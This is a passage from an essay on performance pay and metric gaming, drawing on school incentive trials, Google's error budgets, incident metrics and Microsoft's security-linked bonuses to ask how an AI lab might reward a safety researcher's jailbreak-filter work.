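| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The second row matters for anyone who investigates only spectacular results. Those teachers seem to have cheated to make a poor year look normal.

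Cheating also increased with the stakes. By the strictest definition, about 1.1% of class results looked doctored. In weaker classes (one standard deviation below average), the probation rule added 0.43 percentage points to that rate, and a rule requiring pupils to pass a test to move up a grade added about 0.65. Stronger classes showed no significant change. Neither rule paid teachers a bonus, and during those years the city did not carry out its threat to replace the staff of any elementary school on probation. Teachers cheated most for pupils a little below the national average, who could help most to get a school over the probation line.

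Teachers also cheated more when they had more opportunity. Classes that mixed two grades, and so needed two different tests, were 65% less likely to have a doctored result. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, which is another reason for someone outside Ruth's team to run her test.

Schools also found ways to raise scores without changing answers. Some districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on test days. Daniel Koretz estimated that a Kentucky scheme rewarding teachers raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test used to set the rewards, but by much less on another test that did not affect them.

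### Group prizes in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) tested a milder incentive in western Kenya, where a Dutch charity offered prizes in 50 schools chosen at random from 100. Everyone who taught the upper grades won the same prize if their school did well on the district exams or improved enough. Prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket to a suit worth about $51, or from 21% to 43% of a month's salary. Nearly half of the schools won a prize.

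The charity worried that teachers would push weak pupils out before the exam, so it counted every pupil enrolled at the start. In most subjects an absent pupil got 15 marks out of 100, fewer than the 25 that guessing would probably earn. In English, which had an essay, an absent pupil got zero.

Scores on the prize formula rose by 0.13 standard deviations in the first year and 0.22 in the second. Most of the second-year rise came from attendance at the exam. Averaged across the seven subjects, an absent pupil counted as about 13 marks and a typical pupil who sat the exams got 38, so each extra pupil who turned up added about 25 marks. Teachers got an extra 7% of pupils to sit the exams, which raised the average by about 1.8 marks. Better exam results added only about 1.0. The charity's rule for scoring absent pupils, meant to stop teachers pushing pupils out, gave teachers their easiest way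 to win but did not reduce the dropout rate.

In the second year, pupils did no better on a separate test that earned no prizes and mostly required written answers. They improved more on its multiple-choice questions than on the written ones, probably because teachers had told them never to leave a blank. Schools held more exam-preparation sessions, but teachers still missed about a fifth of school days and set no more homework.

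This is good evidence of a narrow response but weaker evidence that pupils learned nothing. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the results on the two tests could be due to chance. The gain on the prize formula disappeared the year after the prizes ended, mainly because exam attendance returned to normal. Glewwe and colleagues could not tell whether pupils had kept what they learned. They also found no sign that broader learning had suffered, so the extra exam practice doesn't seem to have displaced much of it.

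Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no such increase. This is a small result, but it should worry a lab that plans to evaluate a bonus by survey.

### Unrewarded subjects can gain too

The best evidence against expecting displacement comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly assigned 300 rural government schools to bonuses for individual teachers, bonuses shared by the whole school, or no bonus. Bonuses averaged only about 3% of a year's salary and depended on pupils' average improvement in maths and language, so every pupil's progress counted, not just that of pupils near a pass mark.

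After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus, and on both routine questions and questions that tested understanding. Muralidharan and Sundararaman looked for harmful side effects and found none. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, followed the schools for longer and found that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in maths, 0.35 in language, 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies.

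Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that many of these teachers had time to spare, so they did not need to neglect science. On a typical day, a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. Suppose an hour of good teaching produces one unit of learning and an hour of test drill produces half a unit. A teacher who normally teaches well for two hours a day produces 2 units. If a bonus leads her to do one hour of good teaching and four of drill, she produces 3. But a conscientious teacher who switches from five hours of good teaching to three hours of good teaching and three of drill produces 4.5 units instead of 5.

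Ruth is much more like the conscientious teacher, so a lab whose safety staff already work hard should expect less benefit than the Indian schools got. Spare time can't fully explain the Indian gains, because Kenyan teachers were absent nearly as often and their pupils showed no comparable gains. The Indian scheme also had no easy shortcut like filling empty seats in an exam room, and exam preparation in India may be closer to ordinary good teaching. Teachers' attendance stayed the same in both countries, so the Indian gains came from what teachers did at work.

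Individual bonuses produced a larger gain than shared ones in the second year (0.28 against 0.15), but the difference was only marginally significant. The schools averaged three teachers, so some people may have relied on their colleagues even in a team that small.

Bonuses can also fail to improve pupils' learning, as in the randomised trials in New York and Tennessee that Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite. The Tennessee scheme offered up to $15,000, but only to teachers whose results passed high thresholds, so many teachers may have thought they couldn't earn it.

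### Scores combined with observation

In 2009, Washington DC's public schools introduced IMPACT, a scheme that rated teachers using both test scores and judgement. For teachers of tested subjects, pupils' test gains initially made up half of the rating, and most of the rest came from lesson observations by the head and visiting experts. Most teachers taught untested grades or subjects, so observation counted for much more of their rating. Top-rated teachers could earn bonuses of up to $25,000, while those rated "minimally effective" two years running lost their jobs.

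Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just above and just below the cutoffs between ratings. NBER's *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* summarises their finding that the threat of dismissal led more low-rated teachers to leave and improved the performance of those who stayed. Their 2015 journal article puts the increase in departures at 11 percentage points and the improvement at 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' ratings. Highly rated teachers close to a large pay rise improved by 0.24 standard deviations.

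These gains are in the ratings themselves, so some teachers may only have learned what observers wanted to see. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a US government service that reviews education research, decided that the 2013 draft didn't meet its standards because it left out information about which teachers had dropped out of the data and how similar the groups were at the start. More reassuringly, Melinda Adnot and colleagues (2017) later found that when low-rated teachers left, their replacements' pupils scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in maths.

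Most American states adopted tougher teacher evaluation after 2009, but the country as a whole did not see Washington's results. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg et al., 2023) found no average effect on pupils' achievement, with estimates precise enough to rule out a gain as small as 0.015 standard deviations. Few states attached rewards and penalties like Washington's to their ratings. A trial in Pakistan that paid teachers according to managers' ratings alone suggests that judgement can also work without test scores.

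### Ranking comparable pupils

Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, proposed a rule that has no pass mark and doesn't need the same test every year. It compares each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started from a similar level. After the next test, the pupil's score is the share of that group they beat, and the teacher's pay depends on the average across the class.

For example, each pupil in a class of three might be compared with 20 similar pupils. The first beats 14 of them (0.70), the second started far behind but beats 12 (0.60), and the third started near the top but beats only four (0.20). The teacher's score is the average, 0.50. Helping any of the three overtake one more rival raises that score by the same amount, so the teacher has as much reason to help a weak pupil as one near a pass mark.

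Because only the order of pupils' scores matters, the authorities can write entirely new questions each time. Under an ordinary formula, they would have to work out whether this year's test was harder than last year's. Barlevy and Neal note that people could corrupt this process, called equating, to raise their pay. With new questions, teachers also gain nothing from drilling pupils on an old test. But the average rank would stay at 0.50 even if every pupil learned more, so officials need a separate test, with no money attached, to see whether standards are improving. The scheme also rewards only what the test covers, however often the questions change.

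*Pay by Design*, a trial by Prashant Loyalka and colleagues in 216 schools in western China, compared paying teachers by percentile with two simpler rules, paying them for their class's average score or for its average gain. Teachers paid by percentile got better results, and pupils across the whole class benefited.

Trials in Africa were less favourable to pay for percentile. In Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti and colleagues (2023) tested it against a scheme with several pass marks at different levels. Both raised scores for weak and strong pupils, but the pass-mark scheme was easier to run and more cost-effective. Using several pass marks may remove most of the harm of having only one. In Uganda, Daniel Gilligan and colleagues (2022) found that pay for percentile did not improve maths scores overall but kept more pupils in school.

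A bonus can also change who wants the job. *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) separated this effect from the bonus's effect on effort by randomising twice in Rwanda. The first draw decided which local job markets would advertise performance pay and which a fixed wage. After schools had hired their teachers, a second, unannounced draw decided which schools would actually use performance pay, so some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage got performance pay, and vice versa. Comparing teachers who had answered the same kind of advertisement but got different contracts isolates the effect on effort, while comparing teachers on the same contract who had answered different advertisements isolates the effect on selection.

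The performance contract paid a bonus to the top fifth of teachers, ranked on a combination of their pupils' percentile scores and their own attendance, lesson preparation and observed teaching. By the second year, extra effort had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations, and the total effect, including selection of teachers, was 0.20. Performance pay attracted people who gave less away in a test of generosity, but their pupils learned no less. This is mildly reassuring for labs that fear a bonus would attract the wrong applicants. But new primary teachers in Rwanda are very different from AI researchers choosing between million-dollar offers, and a safety team depends more than a school does on its members' willingness to do work that nobody checks.

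### How much a test can miss

Even a perfect scoring rule can reward only what somebody measures. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2018) estimated how ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina affected their pupils' test scores, absences, suspensions, grades and chances of repeating the year. The teachers who improved behaviour were mostly not the ones who raised test scores, so a rule based on scores alone would leave most of them unrewarded.

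Teachers' effects on behaviour mattered more for pupils' later outcomes than their effects on test scores. According to Education Next's *Teachers’ impact on student behavior matters more for student success*, a pupil whose teacher ranks at the 85th percentile for raising test scores is 0.12 percentage points more likely to finish high school on time than a pupil with an average teacher. For a teacher at the 85th percentile for improving behaviour, the difference is 1.46 percentage points. Using both behaviour and test scores, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects as he could with test scores alone.

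Measures of student behaviour may be informative only while teachers' bonuses don't depend on them, because teachers award grades and can influence who gets suspended. Phi Delta Kappan also warns that such measures are arguably too imprecise for high-stakes decisions, especially without years of data. Jackson does, however, recommend evaluating teachers on several measures.

Jackson's result gives labs a reason not to assume that a researcher with an excellent jailbreak rate is also good at noticing strange transcripts.

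### Writing a rule for a lab

If a lab ties pay to the jailbreak rate, it should pay the bonus in small steps rather than all at one threshold. But the fresh prompts that keep Ruth from training her filter on the test may be harder than the old ones, which would make the filter look worse even if it hadn't changed.

The lab can apply Barlevy and Neal's idea of comparing like with like by running last quarter's filter and Ruth's new one on the same fresh prompts and paying for the difference. Suppose the old filter lets through 24 of 400 new prompts and the new one lets through 10. The share let through has risen from 1.25% on the previous test to 2.5%, but Ruth's filter has stopped more than half of the attacks that the old one let through.

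The comparison should cover wrongful refusals too. Expert readings of Ruth's unmeasured work could also count towards her rating, as lesson observations counted towards teachers' ratings in Washington.

A lab should not copy the ranking of people, because it has far too few comparable cases. A teacher's percentile score averages the ranks of perhaps 30 pupils. If each pupil's rank were an independent draw, an exactly average teacher would almost never score above 0.7 or below 0.3. An average researcher with two comparable projects a year would fall outside that range 36% of the time. Pupils in one class share some of the same luck, so the real difference between teachers and researchers is smaller, but two projects would still be too few.

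Ranking colleagues would also give them a reason to keep useful discoveries to themselves. A Chinese teacher whose pupils compete with pupils at many other schools loses almost nothing by helping a colleague. If Ruth competes only with the three people at the next desks, she could lose the bonus by telling them how she fixed the filter. If she were judged against last quarter's filter instead, she would lose nothing by sharing.

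## Evidence from software engineering on shared limits and individual targets

Most of the hospital and school schemes paid people to do more of something, but a safety team often has to hold back something, usually a release, that colleagues want. Software companies have long experience of this conflict. Developers want to ship new features, while the people who keep a service running know that any change might break it. Google sets a limit on failure that both groups share, and stops new releases when a service goes over it. This approach doesn't depend on paying anyone for reliability.

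Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep Google's services running. *In Conversation* quotes Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the first SRE team, describing the job to Murphy as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations function".

### How an error budget works

A team first agrees on a service-level objective (SLO), a target for how reliable a service should be over some period. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability, explains why the target should be lower than 100%. An improvement in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and users hardly notice it because their own phones and networks fail more often than the service. The gap between the target and 100% is the error budget, which is how much the service may fail before releases stop.

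Suppose the target is 99.9% over any 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget is 0.1% of that, or 43.2 minutes of complete failure. If half of all requests fail for half an hour, that uses 15 minutes of the budget.

| Day | What happens | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A new release takes the service down for 12 minutes | 12 | 31.2 |
| 11 | A network fault makes half of requests fail for 30 minutes | 15 | 16.2 |
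| 19 | Another release takes the service down for 20 minutes | 20 | −3.8 |
| 34 | The first outage drops out of the 30-day window | −12 | 8.2 |

Releases stop on day 19 and start again on day 34. Google mostly counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, since a worldwide service is almost never down everywhere at once. If the target is 99.99% success, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them.

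Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets out rules of this kind for an imaginary game service. When the budget runs out, the team halts every change except security patches and fixes for the most urgent bugs. The halt applies whoever caused the failure, and the cause affects only what developers work on in the meantime. They must work on reliability if their own code was at fault, but they may keep building features if a company-wide network problem was to blame. They must also work on reliability if the service met its target only because someone misclassified errors that should have counted against the budget.

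These rules contain nothing about pay, and Thurgood states that they are not a punishment. Developers who want to launch next week have a reason to test this week's change properly and to help colleagues test theirs, because an outage caused by any one of them delays all their launches.

Individual incentives remain, though. Google acknowledges that it generally judges developers on how fast they ship and SREs on reliability. The error budget works partly because developers want to launch, so they lose something when releases stop. But Google also lets a team that is struggling to launch choose a looser target, so developers can openly get around the budget. It works only if SREs can stop a launch. Ilmo, in *My notes on the SRE book*, records that SREs need strong support from management, because product developers may not welcome a decision to stop releases for the rest of a quarter.

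All of this is testimony from people who designed or used the system, and none of it compares similar teams with and without an error budget. It shows that a large company can run such a rule for years, but not how much reliability the rule adds or whether Google's engineers would have built reliable services without it.

### Protecting the work that no number records

Google also limits routine operations, such as answering alerts, to 50% of an SRE team's time. The rest is for engineering work that should make the service need less attention in future. Ilmo notes that the company redirects any excess operations work until the load falls below half again.

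This is a working example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's recommendation to restrict the alternatives when an employer can't pay for a task directly. Ruth's measured tasks take up about 43% of her time, so a 50% cap wouldn't affect her in a normal week. The cap would matter in the weeks before a release, when the jailbreak test could easily take up all her time.

After a serious failure, SREs write a review called a postmortem. Thurgood's policy requires a postmortem for any incident that uses more than 20% of a four-week budget, with at least one top-priority task to fix the underlying cause. By convention these reviews are "blameless". They describe what people did and what they knew at the time, and assume everyone acted in good faith, so that engineers can admit mistakes without damaging their careers. A bonus for having few incidents would discourage such admissions, because an honest review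 could then cost its author money.

Even the search for a single cause can be harmful. Courtney Nash ran the Verica Open Incident Database, a public collection of reports on software failures. In *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022), she argues that naming a "root cause" gives people an artificial place to stop looking and can lead to blame.

She also recommends studying near misses, and her main example resembles Ruth's odd transcripts. In 2019 an engineer at the software company GitLab noticed that a database server in a test environment couldn't reconnect after a restart. The team found that a security certificate had expired and that somebody had lost the key needed to replace it. The live service was still working only because its old connections had stayed open. Any interruption would have made machines across the system refuse new ones. GitLab fixed the problem before that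 happened, so it would not have counted against an error budget.

### Why repair time makes a poor target

Many companies track mean time to repair (MTTR), the average length of an incident. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations to show that MTTR is poorly suited to judging whether a team has improved. That makes it a weak basis for a bonus, even though quick repairs are good.

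A few very long incidents dominate the average. Suppose a team has 25 incidents in a quarter, of which 24 last ten minutes and one lasts ten hours. Its MTTR is 33.6 minutes. In the next quarter it again has 25 incidents and makes ordinary repairs twice as fast, but two incidents last ten hours instead of one. Its MTTR rises to 52.6 minutes, so it loses its bonus.

Davidovič, a Google engineer, tested how often real data would mislead people in this way, using 350, 798 and 2,186 incidents from three companies. According to Nash (2022) in *Rethinking Reliability*, Davidovič split the incidents into two halves, shortened those in one half and compared the average lengths, then repeated this many times. Nash did the same with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the runs, the average appeared to get longer even though the incidents had been shortened.

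The average can also seem to change when the underlying distribution hasn't. In *MTTR*, the blogger lorin (2024) simulated 25 incidents a month from a fixed distribution with a true average of 15 minutes. A manager looking at the first year's monthly averages would have seen an excellent start, a setback in the third month, a steady recovery until the eighth and a disaster in the twelfth. The distribution was extreme, and lorin offers no data showing that real incidents follow it, but Nash's collection has the same general shape, with many short incidents and a few very long ones.

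An incident's length is also a poor guide to its harm. Nash found no meaningful relationship between how long an incident lasted and how severe it was. One incident at the video company Wistia lasted 116 hours and consisted of updating some logs. People decide when an incident begins and ends, so a bonus based on length would give them a reason to declare it over early.

This is better evidence than most of what software engineers have published about incentives, because anyone with a list of incidents can repeat the test. But it tests the metric, not the people. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck warn that MTTR and raw incident counts create perverse incentives, but they base this on their experience as engineers at the software company Datadog.

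Some companies set repair targets anyway. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target MTTR of under 30 minutes. It also sets a target of dealing with more than 80% of serious incidents within 30 minutes, which one very long outage would hardly affect. This second target has the same weakness as a school pass mark, because once an incident has lasted more than 30 minutes, fixing it sooner no longer helps to meet the target. GitLab partly addresses this by also trying to eliminate incidents that last more than an hour.

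GitLab also aims for its own staff to detect more than 80% of serious incidents before anyone outside the company does, and this target may be more useful to an AI lab. Unlike an incident count, this share improves when staff look harder for them. A team could still inflate it by overstating the severity of minor problems it found itself, so someone outside the team should decide what counts as serious.

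### Bugs, launches and AI use

Joel Spolsky, a software entrepreneur, described the problem with bug counts in his essay *Measurement* (2002). Programmers who are rewarded for fixing bugs can earn more by writing careless code and then repairing it. If managers punish them for having bugs, they have a reason to hide new code from the testers. This is an argument from experience, but it needs few assumptions, because the same people create the bugs and fix them.

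Paying outsiders avoids that conflict but can burden the people who check their reports. The maintainers of curl, a free program that huge numbers of devices use to transfer data, paid for reports of security flaws from 2019 until January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that fewer than one in twenty of the reports they received in 2025 described a real flaw, and he blamed much of this on AI-generated submissions. The project paid only for confirmed flaws, but volunteers still had to read every false report. A lab that pays staff for each vulnerability they find should expect the checking to fall on someone like Ruth and include those hours in the scheme's budget.

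Promotion can reward the wrong work even when no formula exists. Michael Lynch, a former Google engineer, describes an example in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018). He had taken over an old data system and spent much of his time fixing its bugs and writing tests for it. The system became more reliable, but he had no numbers to prove it, and a promotion committee that had never worked with him turned him down because it couldn't see his impact. After that, he judged every task by whether it would help him get promoted. He stopped fixing bugs unless they threatened a launch and looked for new projects with results he could measure.

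This is a first-hand account of displacement, but it comes from only one engineer, who left unhappy, and Google replaced its performance review system in 2022. Other former employees have also complained that launches counted for more than upkeep. They chose to speak up, so their accounts can't show how common the problem was. Lynch's account is most useful as a warning that a committee unfamiliar with Ruth would find it much easier to reward the fall from 3% to 1.25% than her two pages on the seven transcripts.

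AI use is a newer measure of performance. In 2025 *Business Insider* reported that a Microsoft executive had told managers to consider employees' use of AI when judging their performance, and that Meta would make "AI-driven impact" a core expectation in reviews from 2026. Rewarding use is quite different from rewarding impact, because an employee can raise a count of prompts or tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) by having an AI agent summarise documents nobody needs. These reports describe what the companies asked for and are not evidence that staff inflated their figures. A usage count would be a particularly perverse target for a safety team, since some of its most valuable hours go into checking by hand what an AI has already approved.

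### Microsoft's security-linked pay

Microsoft is the closest precedent for tying pay to preventing rare and serious harm. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including senior American officials, through Microsoft's systems. A government review board called the company's security culture "inadequate" in April 2024. The next month Bell announced in *Security above all else* that part of the pay of Microsoft's senior leaders would depend on progress towards security plans and milestones, but he did not say how much.

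Microsoft extended the idea to all employees in August. According to GeekWire, each employee had to set a "Security Core Priority" and discuss it with a manager in regular reviews. The head of personnel insisted in a memo that this was not "a check-the-box compliance exercise". Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security* quotes an internal document that called security work "a key input for managers" when they recommend rewards. Microsoft did not specify how much the change could affect anyone's pay, according to GeekWire. For ordinary staff, the effect was therefore left to managers' judgement rather than set by a formula.

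More is known about the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine one-third of the individual part of each senior leader's annual bonus. Fintool gives the figures for the year to June 2025:

| Part of Nadella's cash bonus | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Financial results | 70% | 117.00% |
| Operational results, including security | 30% | 151.67% |
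| Total | 100% | 127.40% |

Nadella's target bonus was $7.5 million, and he received $9.555 million. Security is one of three parts of the operational score. If the parts count equally, as Smith's one-third implies, security determines 10% of the bonus, or $750,000 at target. Nadella's total pay that year, mostly in shares, was about $96.5 million, according to Microsoft (2025). Failing completely on security, rather than meeting the target, would therefore have cost him less than 1% of his pay. The operational score covers all three parts, so it doesn't show how the board rated security.

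Security affected Nadella's pay much more the year before, when it wasn't part of the formula. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024) explains that he asked the board to reduce his bonus because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, a cut roughly seven times the sum that now depends on security at target. His total pay still rose by more than 60% because the value of his share awards rose so much. It fell to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes that to weaker Xbox revenue.

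Microsoft's published results are mostly a record of activity. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* summarises the company's progress report of April 2025. By then, 99% of employees had completed two required courses, and all 14 deputy security chiefs had drawn up a list of risks. Microsoft had also moved 28,000 people with sensitive jobs onto locked-down virtual computers, which probably makes an attack harder. The course figure is much weaker evidence of better security, because it would be the same if staff had completed the courses only as a formality.

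In July 2025, weeks after the end of the year for which Nadella scored above target, attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. Neither one attack nor a year without one would be enough to prove whether the scheme worked.

This evidence does not show whether linking pay to security made anyone safer. Microsoft changed its pay rules while it was reorganising its security staff and under scrutiny from the government and its largest customers. It also applied the changes across the whole company, which left no comparison group. If it had introduced the employee priority in half of its divisions first, it could have compared how quickly each half fixed known flaws. A lab can still learn from Microsoft how to write such a policy and how small the sums may turn out to be.

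### What an error budget for model safety would need

Parts of safety work resemble running a website. Suppose Ruth's lab handles 50 million conversations a month and wants its filter to screen 99.9% of them, which leaves room for 50,000 unscreened conversations. If a software fault lets through more than that, the lab stops releasing new features until the filter is reliable again. Software can count these failures automatically, and they are common enough for the count to be a useful measure of the filter's reliability.

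Harmful answers are harder to budget for than failed web requests, because a failed request usually produces an error message, while a successful jailbreak looks like an ordinary conversation. The lab would have to grade a random sample of conversations, and a grader like Ruth's, which passed seven bad answers out of 400, would lead it to overestimate how much of the budget remained. Someone outside the product team would also have to approve any loosening of the target. Google can let product managers set it because an outage mainly hurts their own users and revenue, but a misused model can hurt people who have never heard of it.

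Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Google gives the example of a contacts app. If it sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers should fix it promptly, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it would be right to shut down the whole service. A single error budget that counted these failures equally would be useless, so a lab would need separate budgets for different kinds of harm.

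Error budgets don't work for the worst failures. Tim Falzone and Treynor Sloss, the founder of Google's SRE team, wrote in a 2024 article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, that Google's products now have "losses that must never occur—error budgets of zero", by which they meant losses such as privacy breaches and lost data. A budget of 43 minutes of downtime is useful because a team that has used 20 of them can slow down. With a budget of zero, the team gets no such warning, because the first thing to use up the budget is the accident itself. The budget also can't be replenished. Users come back after an outage, but a lab can't take back instructions for a weapon once someone has copied them.

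Setting a tiny budget instead of zero doesn't help much. A lab that accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year would need about 3,000 years without one, under unchanged conditions, to show with 95% confidence that it was meeting that target. Theo Klein, a Google engineer interviewed in Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, says accurate probabilities are very hard to provide without a great many samples.

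Google's engineers have turned to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson's group at MIT. An analyst starts from a loss that must not happen and works backwards to the conditions that would allow it. These conditions are called hazard states, and a system can be in one for a long time before anything goes wrong. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a case from 2021, when a program that adjusts how much computing power each service may use received a wrong figure for an important service. The program scheduled a large cut several weeks ahead to give people time to object, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone, and the cut caused a major outage. The error budget was untouched during those weeks, although the system was already in a hazard state.

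They report that analyses of this kind took only weeks of an engineer's time and found hundreds of ways for things to go wrong. Klein spent an hour and a half running one on a new Google Maps design that everyone had approved, and found about three gaps. These reports again come from enthusiasts, who don't say how many of the problems an ordinary review would have caught.

A lab could base a release rule on hazard states instead of accidents. It might stop releases whenever a model is running without logs or a filter has a known gap like the one Anthropic took eleven months to notice. The rule would cover only hazards that someone has recognised, so it would depend heavily on the people who look for them. It would also put pressure on those people. Ruth's seven transcripts could hold up the release as soon as she reported them as a hazard, so everyone waiting to launch would have a reason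 to want her to call them something else.

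## Using managers' judgement and promotion in place of a formula

A manager who read Ruth's two pages on the seven transcripts could decide they were her best work that month and reward her for them, even though she would have earned nothing for them under any metric. Subjective evaluation can consider any work that a competent person has looked at, and it can discount a good number that someone reached in a bad way.

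Most employers rely on managers' judgement to some extent. Managers decide at least part of the pay of 85% of full-time employees in the United States, according to a figure cited by Andrabi and Brown (2022) in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*. Even at Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment famous for its piece rates, workers earned only about half their pay by the piece. The rest came from a year-end bonus that depended on their supervisor's opinion of things like their dependability, ideas and cooperation. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, contrast this with the car-repair shops at Sears, where mechanics who were paid according to the profit on repairs talked customers into repairs they didn't need.

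### Where judgement goes wrong

Managers can favour friends or people like themselves. Staff who know that their pay depends on a manager's opinion also have a reason to spend time pleasing that manager, by polishing slides or volunteering for a pet project. Economists call these "influence activities". In a safety team, they could include agreeing with the manager that a model is ready.

Managers also tend to give nearly everyone a similar rating. Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, show that even a conscientious manager should do this if he has had little time to look at the work. His best estimate is

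rating = expected performance + weight × (what he saw − expected performance)

weight = t·σₐ² / (t·σₐ² + σₑ²)

Here t is the time he spent observing one person's work on a task, σₐ² is how much true performance varies, and σₑ² is how unreliable an hour's observation is. Suppose σₑ² is four times σₐ². After one hour the weight is 0.2, so if the work looks 10 points better than he expected, he should rate it only 2 points better. After four hours the weight is 0.5, so he should rate it 5 points better. The same weight reduces Ruth's reward for better work, and a manager with twelve people will have less time for her than one with four.

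A busy manager also has to choose what to look at. In Manthei and Sliwka's model, he spends the most time on the tasks he considers most valuable and may spend none on the least valuable. So judgement can cause displacement too. If Ruth's manager thinks odd transcripts rarely matter, he won't read her notes on them, and she will earn no more for writing them than she would under the jailbreak formula.

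### When staff can believe a promise

Ruth could take her employer to court over an unpaid formula bonus. She could not do much about a broken promise to reward "good work", because the lab could simply say that her work wasn't good. Baker and colleagues ask what would stop it. In their model, an employer that breaks its word once is never trusted again, so it compares the bonus it would save now with the profit it would lose later. Let b be the promised bonus, V the yearly profit that depends on trust, and r the discount rate, which measures how much less the employer values money a year from now. The promise is credible only if

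V / r ≥ b

Suppose each researcher's trust is worth $10,000 a year to the lab. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth $100,000 today, so staff can believe a promised bonus of up to that amount. At 50%, the limit is $20,000. Leaders who expect AI systems to do most of the research within a few years may care less about their reputation among researchers, which would have the same effect as a high discount rate. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem at IBM around 1990, when employees stopped believing its promise of lifetime employment as the company's prospects got worse, and IBM moved towards rewarding measured results.

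A good formula can undermine the promise of a bonus based on managers' judgement, because an employer that breaks the promise and loses its staff's trust can still pay them by formula. It would lose only the difference between its profit with trust and its profit with the formula alone. If those profits were $10,000 and $8,000 a year, trust would be worth $2,000 a year, or $20,000 at a discount rate of 10%. Staff would then have no reason to believe a promise of a $50,000 bonus that would have been credible without the formula.

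The table applies Baker and colleagues' equations to the values from one of their illustrations, including a discount rate of 8%. Bonuses are given as shares of what a success is worth to the employer, so an informal bonus of 1 would be ideal. Distortion measures how much the effect of good work on the metric varies from day to day.

| Formula available | Distortion | Formula bonus | Largest credible informal bonus | Surplus, as a share of the best possible |
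|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.69 | 91% |
| Poor | 4 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 94% |
| Fair | 2 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 87% |
| Good | 1 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 58% |
| Very good | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 67% |

A poor formula helps slightly. It makes the relationship more profitable but couldn't support the job by itself, so the employer has more to lose by cheating. A good formula leaves the employer much worse off than having no formula at all. In the journal version, Baker and colleagues (1994) note that a sufficiently effective formula can rule out informal bonuses that would otherwise have worked perfectly.

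The exact figures depend on harsh assumptions, such as staff never forgiving a broken promise. In the model, the person who judges the work also pays for it. Ruth's manager doesn't pay her bonus himself, so he gains little by cheating her. The lab's leaders might gain more if they could save money by telling managers to rate everyone lower. They can remove that temptation by fixing the total bonus pool in advance and letting managers decide only how to divide it.

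Baker and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the employer measures results openly but decides afterwards how much to pay for them. If Ruth's jailbreak rate fell because a new grader was lenient, her manager could pay her less for the drop. *Incentive Effects of Subjective Allocations of Rewards and Penalties* (Cai, Gallani and Shin, 2023) studies a Chinese manufacturer whose managers could depart from the formula in this way. Workers who got more than the formula implied did better afterwards, although managers may have picked people who were already improving.

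### The bonus hidden in promotion

Staff can believe in promotion more easily than in an informal bonus, because the lab needs capable people in senior jobs and gains by choosing them well. If the people who decide on promotions look at a metric, that metric has a price:

hidden incentive strength = rise in the chance of promotion per point × value of promotion

Suppose each percentage point Ruth cuts from the jailbreak rate raises her chance of promotion by two percentage points, and promotion is worth $1 million to her over time in salary and shares. Each point is then worth 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $20,000, to her. That is twice the $10,000 bonus in the earlier example, and Tuesday's work on the filter would be worth $35,000.

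A lab could therefore reject a safety bonus for fear that it would displace other work, while its promotion committee creates a stronger incentive of the same kind. Michael Lynch stopped fixing bugs at Google in response to this sort of incentive. The reward for unmeasured work matters just as much. If Ruth's two pages raise her chance of promotion by a tenth of a percentage point, they are worth $1,000 to her. The lab can narrow the gap between the rewards for measured and unmeasured work by hiding the dashboard from the committee, or by having a committee member read the two pages.

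Past promotion decisions give a rough idea of how much good numbers count toward promotion, but they probably overstate it. People with good numbers are often good at other parts of the job too, and a committee may have promoted them for those.

### Working for the next employer

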